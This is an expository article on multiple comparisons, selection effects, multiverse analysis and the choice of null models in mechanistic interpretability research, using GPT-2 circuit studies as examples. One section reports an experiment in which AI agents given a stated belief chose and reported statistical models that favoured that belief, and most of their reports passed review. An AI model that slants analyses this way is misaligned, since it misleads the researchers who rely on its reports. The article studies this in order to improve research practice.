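# Selection effects and multiple comparisons in tests of mechanisms behind AI behaviour

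## How a test of a mechanism can find one that is not there

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field typically make mechanism claims, which are claims that a particular internal process produces a particular behaviour. They test such a claim by computing a number and comparing it with what they would expect if the claim were false. A number can support the claim by chance, and the chance that at least one does so grows as researchers compute more of them, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. A selection effect is the bias that arises when researchers report a result because it was favourable, out of several they computed or could have computed.

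### A circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, tends to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads, a claim that has been much studied.

The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 12 layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer also has 12 attention heads, 144 in all, which copy information from one token's activations into those of a later token. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. According to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to turn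 attention away from "John", and a third group, called name mover heads, copies the remaining name into the output. A circuit is a subgraph of components, like this one, that supposedly carries out a behaviour.

The evidence came from interventions. Ablation removes a component's activation by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average over other inputs. Activation patching swaps in the activation from another input, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. If a head matters, intervening on it should shrink the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences, that gap averaged 3.56 in the full model. Ablating the heads outside the circuit left an average gap within 0.46 of that, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Interpretability researchers call this closeness "faithfulness".

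Researchers in this field also often use probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can name each feature.

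Even the size of the behaviour depends on what is counted. Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of SAE features on the same model and task, reports an accuracy of roughly 80%. The figures probably differ because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both.

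### What a significance test can get wrong

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a particular head contributes to the task. The null hypothesis is that ablating it leaves the average logit gap unchanged. The network does not vary from run to run, so the only randomness comes from which sentences are sampled. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

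A false positive is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. A false negative is the failure to reject one that is false, and power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size exists. Both errors can also occur in tests of circuits. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A researcher who had tried that experiment first could easily have reached a false negative, concluding that name movers do nothing.

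The threshold of 0.05 limits the risk of a false positive in one test. Let *a* be the threshold and *m* the number of independent tests, and suppose every null hypothesis is true. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *a*. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − *a*)^*m*, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*

If no real effect exists, 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance of producing at least one false positive. With one test on each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the chance is 99.9%, and the researcher should expect about seven "significant" heads even if no head does anything relevant. Tests on related data are rarely independent. When they tend to succeed and fail together, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than the formula gives, but it still grows with the number of tests.

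In the best-known demonstration, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The scanner records a signal from thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and the team tested each voxel for a difference between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. That threshold is fifty times stricter than the usual 0.05, but with 8,064 tests, about eight voxels would still pass by chance on average. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that resemble anatomical structures. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant,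 even with the permitted error rate relaxed to 25%.

Failing to correct for multiple comparisons was a common mistake. In the journal article that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 brain-imaging studies of the relevant kind in *NeuroImage* for 2008, of which 193 had made the correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had done so.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, tested a language model that had learned nothing. They gave BERT, an older Google model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Then they correlated the main directions of variation in each layer's activations with whether the review was favourable. Some of the correlations were significant at p < 0.05. The team deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and did not expect these correlations to survive a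 correction. The risk of false positives is greater with SAEs, where, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out, a researcher may be testing hundreds or thousands of features at once.

### From choice to error

The number of tests was easy to see in the salmon study, but it usually isn't, because the tests take the form of decisions about how to do an analysis. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports a real experiment in which such decisions produced an impossible result. Students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who had listened to another song (p = 0.040). Every figure was correct, but the short version of the report left out a third song, about a dozen other questions, and the practice of checking the result after about every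 ten participants. It also left out that the effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, without which the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues then measured how often these choices produce false positives, using simulated data with no effect in them and a nominal error rate of 5%. A researcher who can choose between two correlated outcomes, or their average, gets a false positive 9.5% of the time. The rate is 7.7% for adding ten observations per group when the first test is not significant, 11.7% for choosing whether and how to control for gender, and 12.6% for choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions. A researcher who uses all four gets a false positive 60.7% of the time, which by the formula above is about what 18 independent tests would produce, though the researcher would not feel that they had run that many.

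Simmons and colleagues rejected the idea of counting the choices and correcting for them, because nobody can say which choices, or how many, contributed to a given finding, and the rule for adjusting the threshold would be one more thing to choose. Work in brain imaging supports their objection. In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, Carp (2012) took ten steps of a standard analysis, listed two to four options for each from the published literature, and arrived at 6,912 ways to analyse a single experiment. He then applied five methods of correcting for multiple comparisons to each. Such a correction covers the voxels within one analysis, but not the choice among 6,912 analyses or among five corrections.

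Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the error rate can rise just as surely when the researcher runs only one analysis as when the researcher tries several and keeps the best. They write a test as T(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for all the decisions about exclusions, coding and comparisons. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value is valid. Trying many values of φ and reporting the best is called fishing. φ may also depend on the data, written φ(*y*). In that case the researcher looks at the data, makes the one choice that seems sensible and runs one test, but different data would have made a different choice seem equally sensible.

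Gelman and Loken's main example is a psychology study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. In reply to criticism, the two psychologists said they had set out to test exactly that hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fit the theory, and so might a difference over another window of days. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all the others, while another team, in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. One scientific hypothesis corresponded to many statistical ones, and the choice among them depended partly on the data.

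Gelman and Loken concede that it is odd to fault researchers for analyses they never ran, but they hold that using p-values requires this, because a p-value is by definition a statement about data that did not occur. The American Statistical Association has since advised that readers cannot draw valid conclusions from a p-value without knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that readers also need to know what the researchers would have done with other data.

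Analysis choices in interpretability can also depend on the results. Wang and colleagues ablated with averages rather than zeros partly because zero is an arbitrary value, but they also mention that zeros had given noisy results. Their choice was very probably right, but they based it partly on results they had already seen.

Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would be a small problem with large effects, large samples and accurate measurement. Interpretability researchers can often generate as many inputs as they like, which is an advantage over psychology, but a smaller one than the number of inputs suggests. The 100,000 sentences in the GPT-2 study came from 15 templates and went through one model, so they give a very precise average for those templates but are much weaker evidence about other phrasings.

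A further selection happens after the analysis, when researchers and journals decide what to publish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects some of the evidence. In standard psychology papers, 96% of results were positive, compared with 44% in Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing before anyone knows the outcome. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. In machine learning, a review of 82 papers on solving the equations of fluid flow found that 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

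If only significant results are published, the share of them that are false depends on three quantities: the false positive rate, the power of the studies, and the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. *The N-Pact Factor*, a study of statistical power in psychology journals, sets out the calculation. Suppose 800 of 1,000 hypotheses are false and the studies have 50% power. With a 5% false positive rate, 40 of the false hypotheses and 100 of the true ones reach significance, so 29% of the published findings are false. With the 60.7% false positive rate that Simmons and colleagues got from four flexible choices, about 486 false hypotheses reach significance, and 71% of the published findings are false even if all 200 true hypotheses also reach significance.

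### Four kinds of failure

Everything so far concerns chance and selecting lucky results. Méloux and colleagues argue that this is the easier part of the problem in interpretability, and they distinguish four ways an explanation of a network can fail.

Estimation error is the kind of failure statisticians know best. It occurs when an explanation would have come out differently with another random seed, dataset or settings, or when a chance result is accepted because nobody corrected for the number of tests. Correcting for multiple tests limits false positives within a stated set of tests, but it does not make a result stable across seeds or datasets, and it does not address the other three kinds of failure.

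Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. Wang and colleagues looked for explanations made of attention heads and left alone the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of each layer, which processes each token separately. They found that GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP after the first. If those MLPs do some of the computation specific to the task, no list of heads will fully describe the mechanism.

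In non-identifiability, several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. A network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If B is ablated by setting it to 0, A alone still reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and the same is true of B if A is ablated. "The circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" therefore both get a perfect faithfulness score, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't decide between them, since each has one internal node. More data doesn't help either, because the example has no noise. A different experiment does help. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit that contains both nodes.

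Something close to this happened when Wang and colleagues compared their GPT-2 circuit with a smaller one that lacked the backup heads. The two were about equally faithful. The smaller circuit looked clearly worse only when they knocked out further heads, either at random or a whole class at a time. A search for the most damaging sets of heads then exposed gaps in both circuits. With some of these sets knocked out, the full circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit gap.

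The last failure is drawing a conclusion that the measured quantity does not support. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) describes a recurring form of it, in which papers use a good faithfulness score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. The same mistake is possible with probes. Méloux and colleagues trained a probe on their random BERT, and it predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than guessing would. This result does not need a correction for multiple tests, because the activations really do contain information about sentiment, which comes in with the words and survives the random layers. The error would be to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment.

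## Listing the choices and measuring how much they matter

Two researchers testing the same claim about a mechanism can differ in dozens of small choices, and sometimes these differences are enough to make their published conclusions conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving small networks that learn to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory explanations of how these networks do it, both in peer-reviewed papers. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that each explanation was partly right, but that the two teams' methods differed too much for a direct comparison. A reader of either paper alone could not have known that another reasonable analysis would give a different answer. To find that out, a researcher has to list the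 choices in a test and measure how changing them affects the result.

### Writing the list

For every choice, the researcher writes down the option taken and the others that a competent colleague could defend. For a test of which components make GPT-2 small answer "Mary" rather than "John", the list might begin like this:

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Wang and colleagues' 15 templates; paraphrases of them; sentences from real text |
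| Corruption (the input that supplies replacement activations) | Three unrelated names; the same two names swapped; the original sentence with random noise |
| Layer | All 12; only the later ones; the one with the largest effect |
| Token position | The last token; the second "John"; every token |
| Component type | Attention heads; MLPs; connections between components; SAE features |
| Metric | Logit gap; probability of "Mary"; how often "Mary" outranks "John" |
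| Threshold | A fixed number of components; a fixed share of the behaviour recovered |
| Baseline | No effect; the average effect of a random head; the effect of a rival circuit |
| Null model | The same network with random weights; random circuits of the same size |
| Seed | Which sentences the program samples; where the training of a probe starts |

A specification is one complete set of choices, with one option from every row. Some entries also need a note on how the researcher chose them, because naming layer 9 in advance is different from picking it because it had the largest effect of the twelve layers.

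Seemingly minor technical choices can change the result. Lan and colleagues point out that switching from logits to probabilities can change how components rank by importance. Some corruptions also push activations outside the range the network normally produces, which may make the measured effect spurious.

A list drawn up from memory will have gaps, because many decisions exist only in the code. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, call a decision silent if it appears in the code but not in the write-up. They cite an experiment by Bertran and colleagues, who had AI agents analyse one dataset many times and sorted the agents' choices into categories fixed in advance. About a third of the 1,120 choices fitted none of the categories, and at least one of these changed the conclusion. Balaji and colleagues therefore build the list from the bottom up, using a language model to extract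 each decision from the code and the write-up and to group the decisions that answer the same question. A person settles the doubtful cases.

### Thirty-six specifications

Suppose a researcher tests one attention head and could defend using any of four statistics, three baselines and three null models. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 specifications. Suppose also that the head does nothing, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the researcher will claim success if any of the 36 is significant.

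If the 36 results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^36, or 84%. If they always passed or failed together, they would amount to one test, and the chance would be 5%. If they behaved like eight independent tests, it would be 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%.

The actual false positive rate depends on how strongly the results are correlated. The four statistics might all come from the same ablation on the same sentences. If those sentences happen to make the head look important by the logit gap, they will probably also make it look important by the probability of "Mary", so the additional statistic adds little to the risk of a false positive. Another test on a fresh sample of sentences adds much more. Simmons and colleagues got a 9.5% false positive rate from two correlated outcomes and their average, which is close to the 9.75% expected from two independent tests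 and well below the 14.3% expected from three.

Counting the options is therefore not enough to find the error rate. The researcher can estimate it by making 1,000 datasets in which the effect is known to be absent, running all 36 specifications on each, and counting the datasets in which at least one specification gives a significant result. If there are 340, the rate is 34%. Dividing the logarithm of 1 − 0.34 by the logarithm of 0.95 gives the equivalent number of independent tests, which is again about eight. The rate can exceed 84% if the tests tend to pass on different datasets, but tests of one claim on the same data rarely do.

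### A grid of circuits in GPT-2

This kind of error rate applies to cases where the mechanism is absent. When the mechanism may well be present, a researcher also needs to know how much the answer depends on the specification. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for the GPT-2 name task. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same account, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document those systems' general logic.

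Mahale treated a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and an automated discovery method scores them all and keeps those with the highest scores. The grid combined seven discovery methods, seven ways of ablating, four sources of corrupted sentences, four metrics, three thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. Only five of the seven ablations use a corrupted sentence, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, and 18,480 specifications in all. Mahale publicly pre-registered the grid and the pass marks before the main run. One discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit satisfied the threshold rule. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

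A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then computed the flip rate, which is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. If *N* is the number of specifications and *n* the number that give a particular statement, the flip rate is

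1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where the sum runs over the different statements. Suppose that 60 of 100 specifications point to the early layers and 40 to the late ones. Of the 9,900 ordered pairs, 60 × 59 + 40 × 39 = 5,100 agree, so the flip rate is 48%. With only two possible statements it can't go much above 50%, and with the nine that occurred in Mahale's grid the ceiling is about 89%.

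The flip rate measures instability, not the false positive rate. In the example, 40% of the specifications are wrong if the early layers are the right answer, 60% if the late layers are, and 100% if the middle layers are, but the flip rate is 48% in every case. If all the specifications shared the same mistake, the flip rate would be zero.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Ignoring circuit size, 47.9% of specifications placed the circuit in the early layers, 43.6% in the late layers and 8.5% in the middle. No statement came close to the 80% agreement that Mahale had proposed as the minimum for filing a claim. The two most common statements contradict each other about where the behaviour mainly lies, but both may reflect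 part of one mechanism, because the circuit that Wang and colleagues described has heads near both ends of the network.

One obvious remedy is for everyone to agree on some of the choices. Mahale tested it by comparing only pairs of specifications that shared an option:

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | |
| Metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 |
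| Discovery method | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Source of corruption | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

Agreeing on the metric reduces the flip rate most, but still leaves it at 59%. Each reduction comes from fixing one choice while all the others remain free. A choice that changes many answers by itself can make little difference when six others are changing them too, so the small reductions further down don't mean that those choices are harmless.

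Circuit size mattered more than anything in the table. It was not one of the pre-registered choices because it resulted from the threshold rule, but when Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to about 27%. This average combines circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all led to the same statement, with circuits of 10 to 2,000 edges, where the flip rate at each size was between 34% and 58%. Analysts usually want a small circuit, so they should expect a flip rate above 27%.

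Size also distorted the comparison between discovered and random circuits. Mahale generated random circuits of matching sizes, and their flip rate was 67.7%, which made the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones. But a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP in the model and always produces the same statement, which lowers the random average. Between circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones, and Mahale concludes that the discovered circuits do carry information. The size-by-size figures make this less clear-cut. More than half of the pairs in that comparison are between circuits of ten edges, where the flip rate was 45% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the discovered circuits were less stable than the random ones.

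The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their edges in common. That would not matter if different sets of edges carried out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the inputs in the Pythia family of language models gave circuits that looked different but did the same thing, which it called phantom specialisation. Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits do not do the same thing, since they succeed on different sentences. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This is a good reply for circuits that work, but the smallest ones were right only about 51% of the time, and a third of the claims came from circuits of ten edges. Two circuits that are both close to guessing will disagree whether or not the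 model has a single mechanism.

The study has one author, covers one model and one task, and takes all its options from one software library. Mahale had pre-registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it by August 2026. The threshold rule also discarded specifications very unevenly. It rejected 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much behaviour the model loses without the circuit, and 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how much behaviour the circuit produces alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the intended 25%. The library lacks some defensible options, but this does not make 73.2% a lower bound, as Mahale claims, because adding options that agreed with the most common answer would lower the rate.

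### Changing the data and the settings separately

In Mahale's grid, everything varies together. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) mostly changes one thing at a time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta. The paper's tasks are the name task, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year.

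Some researchers treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. For each input, they score an edge's importance as the change in the output when they patch that edge. They then average each edge's scores over a sample of inputs and keep the edges with high averages. If the scores vary a lot between inputs, the averages are uncertain, and small changes in them can move edges in or out of the circuit.

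The scores varied a lot across inputs. When Méloux and colleagues computed them exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score was typically about half its mean. Exact scores take too much computation for most work, so researchers usually estimate them with a fast approximation called edge attribution patching. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

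To see what this does to circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling (sampling from the original inputs with replacement) and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. Averaged over models and tasks, the index was 0.56. It was higher when they instead generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80).

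These averages combine very different results. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, every resample gave exactly the same circuit. For the name task, the index was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and below 0.4 in both Llama models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small would qualify.

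Changing the settings could change the circuit more than changing the data did. On the years task in one Llama model, two of seven configurations of the discovery method produced circuits that shared less than 10% of their edges with the most typical of the seven. Those two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs, about as often as the typical circuit did, so faithfulness would have given a researcher no reason to prefer one over another. On the name task in the same model, all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. As with Mahale's smallest circuits, instability among explanations that all fail is weak evidence about the explanations that researchers would publish.

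Méloux and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they varied several settings at once for the years task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when circuits share a small core but differ elsewhere. A researcher could reasonably report that core and describe the rest as uncertain. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability does not prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because some of the instability may come from small samples or from the approximation.

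### Reading a multiverse

Mahale's grid is an example of a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every combination of the choices they consider defensible and report all the results. Steegen and colleagues introduced the name in 2016. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest and marks under each one the options that produced it. A reader can then see, for example, whether all the large effects come from ablating with zeros.

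Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that a multiverse has an advantage over corrections for multiple tests, because it needs no record of which analyses the researchers ran and no guess about what they would have run if the data had been different. But they warn that it misleads as a way of answering a research question when its analyses don't all estimate the same quantity. Different questions can have different answers, so the spread of results then mixes uncertainty about the answer with vagueness about the question. They cite a large multiverse in political science with highly variable reported results. Auspurg reanalysed it and found that many of the models were no longer justified once she had settled on a clear quantity to estimate, and that those models had produced much of the spread.

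The objection applies to mechanism tests because sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things. A circuit may be able to produce a behaviour alone while the rest of the model can also produce it without the circuit. Some of Mahale's 73% surely comes from this difference, which would help explain why the metric mattered more than any other choice. It can't be the whole explanation, since the flip rate was still 59% within a single metric. Rohrer and colleagues also accept mixed targets when the purpose is to criticise a practice, if researchers might plausibly have used any of them. Mahale asked whether two analysts would file the same statement, and an analyst might well use either metric.

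The share of specifications that give an answer is also not the probability that the answer is right. Of the specifications, 41% support Mahale's leading claim, partly because the threshold rule happened to spare one metric. A grid also gives every combination equal weight, while real analysts may favour a few. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) had at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data for one claim from each of 100 published studies. Of the reanalyses, 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, 74% reached the original conclusion, and only 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Conclusions were much more stable than effect sizes, though the analysts could see the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the published answer.

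### When AI agents run the analyses

Until recently, the work of writing and running analyses limited how many a researcher could try. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a paragraph stating a belief on the question, then asked it to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, using the earlier results as a guide if it chose, and then picked one of the 100 models to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

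On every question, agents with opposite stated beliefs reported different results. For immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real relationship. In the logs, the gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents chose which models to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report.

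Reading the reports would not have exposed this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40, though the experts often disagreed. Similar gaps appeared when Miao and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so differences in the question don't explain the gap. None of the four questions was about neural networks, but an agent that runs ablations has the same freedom to try another metric after a disappointing result.

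Their proposed remedy uses the agents' logs. From about 6,000 models that agents with opposing or neutral instructions had fitted to the immigration data, they kept the 4,392 that passed review, and treated these as the range of analyses someone might have reported. The m-value of a published result shows how extreme it is within that range:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the published one, share at or above it)

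An m-value describes how a result would vary with new analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how it would vary with new data and the same analysis. One human team had reported an effect 12 standard errors below zero. Its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were as strongly negative. Of 897 human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' range.

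Miao and colleagues interpret this excess as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also arise if people use methods that agents do not. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had produced. An m-value also depends on the agents and their instructions, although 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of 0.05 when the reference set came from a different company's model. A low m-value does not prove that an analysis is wrong, since an unusually good analysis would also get one.

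Researchers can also restrict what the agents see during the work, as *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) does for 324 finance papers. One agent fixes the list of alternative specifications and the method for judging their significance before any agent estimates one. The agents that prepare and review the data may not test the effect in question, and none may read a published critique of the paper. A team testing a circuit could similarly have one agent list the prompts, metrics and thresholds before another runs the first ablation.

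## Choosing the null model

A high score supports a mechanism claim only if the same method would have returned a lower score without the mechanism. To check this, researchers apply the method to a null model, which is a version of the network or data with the claimed mechanism removed. Removing the mechanism always removes other things too, so whether a score looks unusually high can depend on which null model it is compared with.

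### Nulls that are false for a dull reason

Suppose a researcher claims that a network computes whether a review is favourable, and tests the claim by comparing a probe's accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose also that the probe could reach 60% from the words alone, even if the network passed them through without any useful processing. With 100 reviews, an accuracy of 60% is two standard errors above chance, and the p-value is about 0.03. With 1,000 reviews, it is 6.3 standard errors above chance, and the p-value is below one in a billion.

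Correcting for multiple comparisons would not help, but a null model that also has access to the words would. A researcher who ran 10,000 such tests and made the significance threshold 10,000 times stricter would still reject the null hypothesis with 1,000 reviews. As with the probe on a random BERT, the rejection would be correct, but inferring from it that the network computes sentiment would be a mistake. More data makes this mistake more likely, because with enough data any difference between the network and the null model becomes significant, whatever its cause.

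The researcher should list the uninteresting reasons a score could be high and choose a null model to which they also apply. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes this a rule for claims about a variable inside a network. The null should match the real analysis in every irrelevant respect that its construction allows, but carry no information about the variable's value. The researcher then measures and reports any irrelevant differences that remain, and counts only the score's excess over the null as evidence.

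### What each null removes

The simplest null is guessing. If 70% of the reviews are favourable, a probe can reach 70% accuracy by always answering "favourable", so that is the baseline. Beating it shows that the activations contain some information about whether a review is favourable, but that information may have come straight from the input.

In a shuffled-label null, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the inputs and repeats the analysis, including any search for the best layer or feature. The resulting scores show how well the procedure can do through overfitting and searching alone. The null doesn't control for information in the words of the inputs, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels.

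Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to deal with probes that memorise. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also gets 95% of the random labels right, its accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents grammar. In Eftekharizadeh's summary, the general lesson is to compare a probe with a control task of matched complexity.

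Control tasks measure what the probe can learn. To find out what training contributed, researchers randomise the network. They can replace every weight, including the embeddings, the activations the network looks up for each token before its first layer. Each token then has a meaningless but still distinct embedding. They can also keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers that follow, which tests whether those layers add anything. Other options are to randomise a single layer or to use a copy of the network saved partway through training.

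A random rotation applies the same randomly chosen rotation to all the activations at one layer. It preserves every length and angle, so a standard linear probe does equally well before and after, which makes the rotation useless as a null for such a probe. It is useful when the claim concerns particular neurons. For example, if one neuron tracks the sentiment of reviews unusually well, the researcher can rotate the activations many times and see how well the best axis tracks sentiment each time.

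Claims based on interventions need nulls that are also interventions, because almost any edit to a network's activations changes its output somewhat. If the claim is about a direction in the activations, the null can be edits along random directions. These directions can be uniformly random or covariance-matched, meaning that they vary in the same way as real activations. If the claim is about attention heads or other components, the null is a random set of components matched for number, type and layer, like the equal-sized random circuits in Mahale's study.

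| Null | Preserves | Destroys | False positive if | False negative if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Label frequencies | Any use of the activations | The input words reveal the property | The sample is small |
| Shuffled labels | Activations; fitting procedure | Link between inputs and labels | The input words reveal the property | Fits to shuffled labels still pick up part of the mechanism |
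| Control task | Activations; word identity; probe | Meaning of the labels | Similar words share real labels, which makes them easier to learn | Word identity is so clear that a probe can learn any labels |
| Fully random weights | Architecture; input text | Everything learned | Only the trained embeddings hold the property | Random layers pass on enough of the input |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Architecture; embeddings | Learned processing after the embeddings | Trained layers merely keep what random layers blur | The embeddings alone give a near-perfect score |
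| Random rotation | Lengths; angles; whatever a linear probe can read | Alignment with neurons and later layers | Some neurons are unusual for other reasons | The claim is not about particular neurons |
| Uniformly random direction | Site and type of edit | Relation to the data | Any typical direction would have an effect | Random edits disrupt the network |
| Covariance-matched direction | Site and type of edit; spread of activations | Relation to the property | The fitting procedure favours effective directions | A few dimensions dominate the activations |
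| Random matched components | Number, type and layer | The particular selection | The chosen components matter for every task | The random sets contain backups or parts of the mechanism |

A researcher who uses several of these nulls should say in advance how to combine them. Requiring the claim to beat every null cannot raise the false positive rate above that of the strictest null alone. Running all of them and reporting only those the claim beats is a selection effect.

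### Comparing a network with random copies of itself

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues set out a general test that works with any of the randomised networks. The researcher computes a statistic on the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe. The researcher then makes *B* randomised networks, runs the entire method on each, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (*B* + 1)

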